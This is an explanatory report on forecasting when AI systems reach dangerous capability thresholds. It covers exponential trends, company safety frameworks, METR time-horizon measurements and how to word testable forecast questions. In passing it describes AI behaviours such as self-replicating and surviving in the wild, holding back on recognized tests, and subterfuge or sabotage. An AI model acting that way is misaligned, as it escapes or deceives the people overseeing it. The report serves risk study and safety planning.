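# Forecasting when AI systems will reach dangerous capability thresholds, and how far exponential trends can be trusted

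## What is being forecast, and why a date is wanted

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will first be able to do things that could cause severe harm, such as working for weeks without supervision, copying themselves onto computers without authorization, or swaying opinion on a mass scale. AI developers write such abilities into policy as capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or regulator treats an AI system as posing a new kind of severe risk. Forecasters usually start from a measured trend, very often exponential, and extend it until it reaches the threshold.

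Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made an estimate of this kind in April 2024 on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024). Klein asked him to guess how many years away the upper levels of Anthropic's own safety policy were. The policy calls these levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic was then at ASL-2. Amodei answered that ASL-3 could easily come that year or the next, and that ASL-4 could happen "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". When Klein reacted with alarm, Amodei replied that he was a believer in exponentials, but that he could be wrong.

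Amodei had described ASL-4 earlier in the conversation. For misuse, it meant models that let states such as North Korea, China or Russia greatly strengthen their offensive military capabilities. For autonomy, it meant models "pretty close" to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild", which he placed perhaps one step short of models that raise truly existential questions. His forecast window therefore covers models coming close to survival in the wild, and he attached no probability to it. Anthropic had also not yet fully specified ASL-4 when he made the forecast.

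Amodei tied ASL-3, the nearer and more concrete level, to misuse of biology and cyber technology. For biology, the level would apply once national security experts judged that a model substantially raised the risk of biological weapons, by something like 20%, compared with a Google search. He conceded that the models of 2024 gave only a small uplift (how much more people can do with an AI system than without it) and that nobody had direct hard evidence of anything worse. He expected worse because of the exponential trend. The episode also touched on persuasion, and its notes list Anthropic's study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, but Amodei did not include persuasion in the definition of either level he gave Klein.

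The trend he had in mind comes from scaling laws, which are observed regularities linking a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Klein warned listeners that these observations cover only a few years, and that calling them laws overstates what they are. Amodei did not really dispute this. He said his only evidence was that the predictions had held for the last few years, and that he was "just expecting by induction" that they would go on holding. He thought the technology was eerily predictable, but that its effects on society were very hard to predict. In a 2026 essay, Amodei still relied on the same trend, writing that if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

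Three capabilities recur in this subject. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, and its most consequential form is research automation, in which AI systems do AI research with little or no human labour. Self-replication is a system's ability to obtain resources, run copies of itself elsewhere and keep them running without human help. Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do, and the worry is that AI systems could do so at scale. Biological and cyber thresholds also matter, because developers have already had to act as though some had been reached.

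### Safeguards take longer to build than models take to improve

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to the safeguards required once a model reaches them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. For example, if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that a determined user could not get that help from the model and that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

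A developer that commits to adding safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous capability needs a forecast of when that will happen, because it cannot install the safeguards on the day a model passes the test. These if-then commitments were appealing partly because they seemed to need no forecast. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never can sign the same commitment, since the second group expects to pay for little more than some testing.

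Anthropic's history gives a rough idea of the delay. The company published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In October 2024 it described its ASL-3 deployment safeguards as still under construction, with four planned layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterward, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request that get a model to break its rules). Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, according to its account of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026), twenty months after publishing the first policy and seven months after describing the work as under way. One case is weak evidence for a general lead time, and the harder safeguards of later levels could well take longer.

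Testing is also slow. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests the company can run, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

Developers can allow for this with a buffer, acting when tests show that a model is near a threshold rather than clearly over it. But how wide the buffer should be depends on how fast models are improving, so choosing a width involves a forecast. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". In 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It relied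 on rough estimates instead, and noted that quantitative predictions "may become necessary".

If a developer's safeguards are not ready in time, its fallback is to stop deployment or development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an independent evaluator's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, lists conditions for halting each among the shared components. This fallback has become weaker. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, while keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The company's reason was that a developer pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

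Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that frameworks never depended on ironclad promises. He says one of their original purposes was to make companies hurry, because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. That seems to describe fairly how the ASL-3 work got done. Early warning is more valuable if companies will not stop at a threshold, because they then have to prepare before they reach it. The Carnegie paper describes similar planning, in which a company expects the capability in N years and staffs its security and safeguards teams to finish by then.

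### Doubling times and the two ways of drawing them

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Klein used the coronavirus as an example. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand after 30 days, a million after 60 and a billion after 90, though the process is the same in the third month as in the first.

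For AI, forecasters most often track the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table starts at one hour and covers three years of growth, with task length doubling every seven months in one column and every four months in another. The last column shows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. It starts at almost the same rate as the four-month column but has a ceiling of 100 hours.

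| Months from start | Doubling every 7 months (hours) | Doubling every 4 months (hours) | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 5.9 | 23 | 19 |
| 24 | 11 | 64 | 39 |
| 30 | 20 | 181 | 65 |
| 36 | 35 | 512 | 84 |

After three years the slower trend has reached a little under a working week and the faster one about three months of full-time work. To find when a trend meets a threshold, count the doublings still needed and multiply by the doubling time:

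waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

A threshold of 160 hours, roughly a working month, is 7.3 doublings above one hour. Reaching it would take 51 months at the slower rate and 29 at the faster. An error in the starting value has a limited effect. If the system could really manage two-hour tasks at the outset, the date would move earlier by only one doubling time, whereas an error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the entire wait proportionally.

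A developer that needs twenty months to build safeguards has to start while its models still look harmless. At a four-month doubling time, twenty months is five doublings, so the work has to start when the models are at one thirty-second of the threshold. At a seven-month doubling time, it has to start when they are at about one seventh.

How alarming a trend looks depends a good deal on the chart's vertical scale. An ordinary scale gives equal distances to equal numbers of hours. If the four-month column is plotted this way on a chart ten centimetres tall, with 512 hours at the top, the point for month 12 sits less than two millimetres above the bottom, month 24 sits just over one centimetre up, and the final year's growth fills the rest. The curve looks flat for a long stretch and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so each doubling takes up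 the same height. On that scale, months 12, 24 and 36 stand at 3.3, 6.7 and 10 centimetres, and the points form a straight line. The seven-month series also forms a straight line there, with a gentler slope that reaches 5.7 centimetres, while on the ordinary scale it stays near the bottom.

Forecasters prefer the logarithmic chart because a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend, and because people can extend a straight line by eye. But it also makes enormous increases look routine, even though the top centimetre or so of the chart covers more hours than everything below it.

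### Why an S-curve is hard to spot early

The last two columns of the table agree to the first decimal place at six months. They differ by about 6% at twelve months and by about 18% at eighteen, which is easy to miss given the noise in testing. The difference becomes unmistakable only in the third year, when one column reaches six times the other.

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve and the one used in the table, falls below the exponential by a percentage roughly equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling is 100 hours, a system at 7.5 hours is about 7% below the pure exponential, and one at 39 hours is 39% below. Early data are therefore very weak evidence of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Forecasters who believe in a ceiling and those who believe the line will stay straight both have to argue from the causes of growth, such as limits on money,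 chips or data.

An S-curve can cross a dangerous threshold almost as soon as an exponential does. If the threshold is 40 hours, the exponential crosses it after about 21 months, and the S-curve, which levels off at 100 hours, crosses it after about 24. The S-curve would never reach a threshold of 160 hours. All exponentials end, but how much comfort that offers depends on where the ceiling lies relative to the threshold.

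### Three different things people mean by a date

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some threshold is first crossed in 2027, 15% for 2028, 10% for 2029, 8% for 2030, 20% spread evenly over 2031 to 2035, and 27% for later or never. The most likely year is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The probability of a crossing by the end of 2028 is 35%. All three figures summarize the same forecast, and a headline writer could honestly use any of them, but "most likely 2027" and "80% likely not to be 2027" will leave readers with very different impressions.

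Forecasts of AI are often lopsided. If the present trend continues, the date is early, but delays can last decades, so the median falls later than the most likely year. Neither date is a safe deadline for people building safeguards. A team that finishes on the median date has an even chance of being late.

Public statements mix these forms. Amodei's "anywhere from 2025 to 2028" is a range with no stated probability, which makes it hard to score. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a more usable claim from Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark's median is therefore no later than 2028, though his most likely year could be earlier.

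*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years of the review. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly a difference in what people were asked. In the 2023 survey, the median for the full automation of labour, which depends on businesses adopting the machines, was 2116. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently could move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

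## Stating a threshold so that a forecast can be checked

Nobody can now settle Amodei's 2024 forecast about ASL-4 by waiting for Anthropic to announce that level. In the third version of its policy, the company stopped sorting its capability thresholds by AI Safety Level (ASL) and began asking for strong arguments that risk is low. "ASL-3" is now mainly the name of a set of protections. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to give much advance detail on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A forecaster who uses a company's threshold therefore needs to name the policy version, because the threshold may change before the forecast date.

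### What the companies' texts cover

The table paraphrases three developers' thresholds for the capabilities this report covers. The OpenAI column follows the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind column follows the Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used the same two versions in its July 2026 comparison of the companies. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but two weeks later it was still judging models by the existing one.

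| Capability | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Acceleration: use of the model has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates. Automation: the model can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |
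| Self-replication | No separate threshold | No threshold; a topic for further research | No separate threshold |
| Persuasion | No threshold | No threshold | A model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation |

Self-replication, the ability Amodei described, has no threshold of its own in any column. The companies' policies around the time of his interview did cover it. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, put a model that could survive and replicate in the wild at the top level for autonomy. Google DeepMind's first framework, published a month after the interview, had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests of autonomous replication. All three companies later shifted their attention to research automation.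 The closest threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers systems with extensive access and some capacity for subterfuge, which could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in 2023 but dropped it in April 2025, leaving the problem to its usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in September 2025. Someone who forecast in 2024 when a leading developer would declare a persuasion threshold crossed would naturally have relied on OpenAI to judge the outcome. A year later OpenAI no longer tracked the category, and the developer that then took it up, Google DeepMind, used a different test.

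Even where companies cover the same risk, their thresholds can measure different things. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber security levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the extra harm to expect from it. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It deferred the decision in its 2025 policy and dropped the category in 2026. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical cyber level, so a forecast of "the year AI crosses the critical cyber threshold" refers to OpenAI's threshold.

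### Showing a capability and failing to rule it out

A developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability by watching it perform the dangerous task, or something very close to it. Much more often, the developer only finds that it can't rule the capability out. For example, once models pass Anthropic's quick biology tests, the tests no longer show that the models are safe, but nobody has yet seen a model perform the dangerous task.

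Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons. It had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had this capability, but version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force at the time, allowed a model to stay under the lighter ASL-2 protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

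The evidence did not become much clearer afterward. Anthropic ran trials of how much its models improved people's written protocols for a biological task, and Anterola and colleagues collect the results. Claude Opus 4 improved raw scores by a factor of 1.82. Claude Opus 4.5 improved them by a factor of 1.97, just short of the cutoff of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, helped slightly less than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and reported without confidence intervals, and a model that recognizes a test may hold back, so neither the near miss nor the dip is strong evidence. In April 2026, nearly a year after activating the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it was still hard to be confident whether a model passed this threshold.

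The company also acknowledged that month that many models already met its higher threshold, on novel weapons, if the wording was taken "at face value". It did not think those models posed the danger it had meant to describe, and it revised the threshold in May. A forecast tied to the literal text would have resolved yes while the question of the intended danger was still open. Amodei's guess that ASL-3 could arrive in 2024 or 2025 is ambiguous in the same way. It was correct if activating the safeguards counts as arrival, but it remains unsettled if someone has to demonstrate the capability.

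The gap between preliminary evidence that a model meets a threshold and confirmation is sometimes too short to matter much to a forecaster. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had shown that Astra did meet it. The cyber and biology cases probably differ because a developer can test a model by letting it attack a realistic computer network, but cannot let a novice make a biological weapon.

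A developer can also be right that a capability is absent but fail to show it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found such surveys hard to calibrate. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

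METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Based on the original report alone, it would likely have disagreed. So a question that resolves on "the developer reports that the threshold has not been crossed" can resolve correctly even when the developer's reasoning is poor, and the next such report may be wrong. Anthropic had warned in February that confidently ruling out its research threshold was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like.

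### Thresholds based on the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that an outsider could audit and apply to every company. For misuse, they propose a floor based on expected harm, which they calculate for each route of attack as

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and the threshold concerns how much AI adds to the total. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI help raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the figure becomes $45 million, of which AI has added $25 million. The calculation also depends on how the developer releases the model, since open weights reach attackers that a service for vetted customers would not. A model could cross such a threshold on the day its developer publishes the weights,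 without becoming any more capable.

The inputs are rough. The paper's estimate of worldwide cyber harm is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and its values for individual attack routes are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues could not derive a number for biology because sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to provide frequencies for checking a model.

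For automated AI research, they base the threshold on the speed of progress instead of on harm. An auditor would measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and test whether a new model breaks that trend. This approach is attractive because all three companies already have language about accelerating progress that such a floor could cover, and because an auditor could apply the test without deciding what it means to replace a researcher.

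Anthropic's own threshold is more exact. To meet it, the company must "observe or expect" a rate of progress that is double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In the company's example, a baseline year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

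Doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress, and probably easier, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. The February 2026 wording, which referred to compressing two years of progress into one, could be read as either condition. Two forecasters using that wording could have given very different dates even if they expected the same events. Anthropic clarified the wording in April.

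The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish. A company could make 81-fold progress in a year by buying enough chips to increase its computing power 27-fold, alongside the usual threefold gain in efficiency. It could make the same progress with the usual threefold growth in computing power and a 27-fold gain in efficiency, because AI systems were doing the research. A measure of overall progress would not distinguish the two cases. Anthropic therefore also requires it to be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration. The three steps that Anterola and colleagues propose detect a change of pace but do not identify its cause.

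That omission is defensible when the threshold is used to trigger precautions, since fast progress shortens the time for building safeguards whatever its cause. It is a serious weakness for forecasting, because a speed-up that comes from spending ends when the money runs out, while one that comes from automation could lead to more automation and further speed-up. But "plausible" and "substantially" don't specify measurable amounts, and companies have been adding staff, chips and AI assistance all at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

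In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by the threshold factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it seemed plausible the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from its figures. With Anthropic's ninefold baseline, an acceleration of 1.97 means 76-fold progress in a year, while an acceleration of 2 means 81-fold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

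METR published a broader study on the same day, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated current progress at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On the ninefold baseline, a year's progress would be between 17-fold and 729-fold across that range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check the attribution.

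The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. METR's public case relies on a composite capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. A LessWrong commenter redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the points also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The jump alone would not explain the data, but if it was a single event and the lasting slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, progress has not doubled as the policy defines it. Which reading is right depends on whether similar jumps will follow, and a handful of models is too few to tell.

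Anthropic then declared the threshold met. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it said it based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the technical report on its new model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the technical report is about a single model, while the filing is about a trend. But the question "Will Anthropic's AI cross its research threshold by the end of 2026?" would resolve yes based on the filing and no based on the technical report.

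The word "expect" is justified because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a doubling to show up in its scores will act late. But it also makes the threshold depend on a forecast, so anyone who predicted the date of this crossing was in effect predicting Anthropic's own forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

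### Turning "survive in the wild by 2028" into a question

No observation could show whether a model fits Amodei's description of ASL-4, because being "pretty close" to replicating and surviving in the wild has no definite cutoff. Dropping "pretty close" leaves a capability that someone could test once six things are specified.

**System.** Developers have internal models that are stronger than the ones they release. A question about "AI systems" can therefore resolve months before one about released models, and the public may not know. Mowshowitz observes that, in the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration, one could argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but not after taking internal models into account.

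**Elicitation** is testers' use of prompts, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do. A model that refuses to copy itself may succeed in doing it after its developer has trained the refusal away. The question has to state whether such training is allowed, and how much money and computing time each attempt may use.

**Environment.** Nobody should release a self-replicating system onto the open internet to check a forecast, so the test needs a simulated internet. The meaning of "in the wild" then depends on how the testers set up the simulation. The system may start with its own weights and a funded cloud account, or it may have to steal the weights and earn the money, with or without a security team hunting it. The forecast also needs to state how long the system must keep running to "survive".

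**Success rate.** A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts might be dangerous if it can try a hundred times, but a single success in a test may be luck. Suppose the rule is at least five successes in ten attempts. A system with a true success rate of 50% passes 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% passes 15% of the time. If the developer may test every new model, one will probably pass by luck well before a typical attempt succeeds, so the forecast question should require the system to pass twice.

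**Judge.** The developer knows the most about whether its system has crossed the threshold, but it also has the most at stake. An outside evaluator is more credible, provided it can see the logs and publish its verdict, even if the developer redacts the details.

**Date.** A model's completion, its test and the publication of the result can fall in different years. The question's author must specify which date counts and how the question resolves if nobody runs the test. If it resolves to "no" by default, a forecaster who is sure the capability will exist may still have to answer "unlikely" because they doubt anyone will fund the test. Alternatively, a panel chosen in advance could rule on the available evidence.

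Here are two ways of filling in the blanks. Each is a fair reading of the original words.

| | Lenient wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| System | Any model, released or not | A model on public sale |
| Elicitation | Developer may retrain it for the task | Standard tools and instructions only |
| Environment | Simulated network; system starts with its weights and a funded account; no defenders | Simulated network; system must obtain its weights and money; a security team tries to remove it |
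| Survival | A copy is still running after 24 hours | A copy is still running after 90 days |
| Success rate | 5 of 10 attempts, repeated once | 9 of 10 attempts, repeated once |
| Judge | Developer's published report | Outside evaluator with full logs |
| Date | Test finished by 31 December 2028 | Verdict published by 31 December 2028 |

Suppose the lenient task takes a skilled person 8 hours and the strict one 256 hours, a difference of five doublings, and that the higher success rate requires two more. The strict version then comes 28 months after the lenient one if each doubling takes four months, and 49 months after if each takes seven. If a system met the lenient wording in December 2026, the strict wording would be met in April 2029 or January 2031. The forecaster who used the lenient wording would win the bet with two years to spare, and the one who used the strict wording would lose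 it, although both expected the same rate of progress.

The hours are invented, and the true gap could be wider, because a security team learns from each attempt while a fixed task stays the same. It could also be narrower if surviving for a day takes most of the skills needed to survive for months. Either way, the wording of the threshold can move the forecast date by more than the twenty months Anthropic took to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place. A developer planning safeguards would do best to forecast both versions, using the lenient one to decide when to start work and the strict one to judge how long a weaker defence might hold.

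## Choosing a measure that can be followed for years

The gap between the lenient and strict versions of the self-replication question came from invented task lengths. Replacing them with real figures requires a measure of AI ability with several years of past results. Its scale must extend at least to the threshold, or it will stop registering progress before models get there. Scores for old and new models must be comparable, because results from unrelated tests do not form a trend. The forecaster must also be able to say which score would count as reaching the threshold.

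A single benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%, usually stops distinguishing between models too soon to be followed for years. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%, however much they differ in ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach this upper state, called saturation, within years or even months.

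Switching to a harder test leaves room for scores to rise, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap of 10 percentage points between two systems on MMLU corresponded to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. When Costa converted the percentages to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), the gaps were about equal. So whether progress looks faster on the new exam depends partly on how the analyst expresses the scores.

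Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any measure avoids this problem. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which every step is the same size. Lewis argues that benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. One partial answer is to borrow a unit from outside AI, as the evaluator METR did with human working time.

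### From human working time to a horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method, which uses 170 automatically scorable tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security. Sixty-six are single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest take between a minute and 30 hours, including seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

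Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary kind. For 21 tasks METR had no usable timing, so researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, for each model, the researchers fitted the curve

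p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

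Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds falls linearly with the logarithm of task length, so the odds are even midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint is √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes, which gives the model a horizon of one hour. From the short tasks to the long ones, length rises 16-fold and the odds fall 16-fold, so β equals 1. The formula then simplifies to p = h/(h + t), which predicts success on 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

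The example is close to a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon when METR published the method in March 2025. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives its horizon as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

A one-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A tester can't create a longer task by bundling short ones together. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could share them out. METR wants tasks that can't be split up so easily, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

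Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizons ran from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. On that line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

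### How a new set of tasks changed the trend

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and correcting 53. It then retested 14 models. The table compares the results, with 95% intervals.

| | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
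| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

On the new tasks, the same older models scored lower than before and the same newer ones scored higher, which made the trend line steeper. A doubling time of 131 days is roughly sevenfold growth a year, compared with less than fivefold at 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Costa compared the seven systems in the audit that had scores on both versions and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. That difference alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, which is most of the drop to 131. A forecaster who took the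 January figures as evidence that AI had sped up would mostly have been responding to the change in tasks.

The revised task suite also had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. In May, METR began warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

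Lengthening the scale is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The cost roughly doubles each time the horizon doubles, so a scale based on human completion times becomes harder to maintain as the models approach the thresholds.

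METR nonetheless extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on how well public models do at work relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the added tasks are "estimated" to take people far longer than the originals. It reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models did worse on work that called for judgement. Because the tasks have changed again, comparing one horizon from the old set with one from the new would not give a reliable growth rate.

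### Why the slope is firmer than the level

If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, the line would be one doubling too high, but its slope would be the same. Many of the likely errors are of this kind. For example, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. A one-hour horizon in contractor time would then be between 3 and 12 minutes in maintainer time, but the doubling time would be the same.

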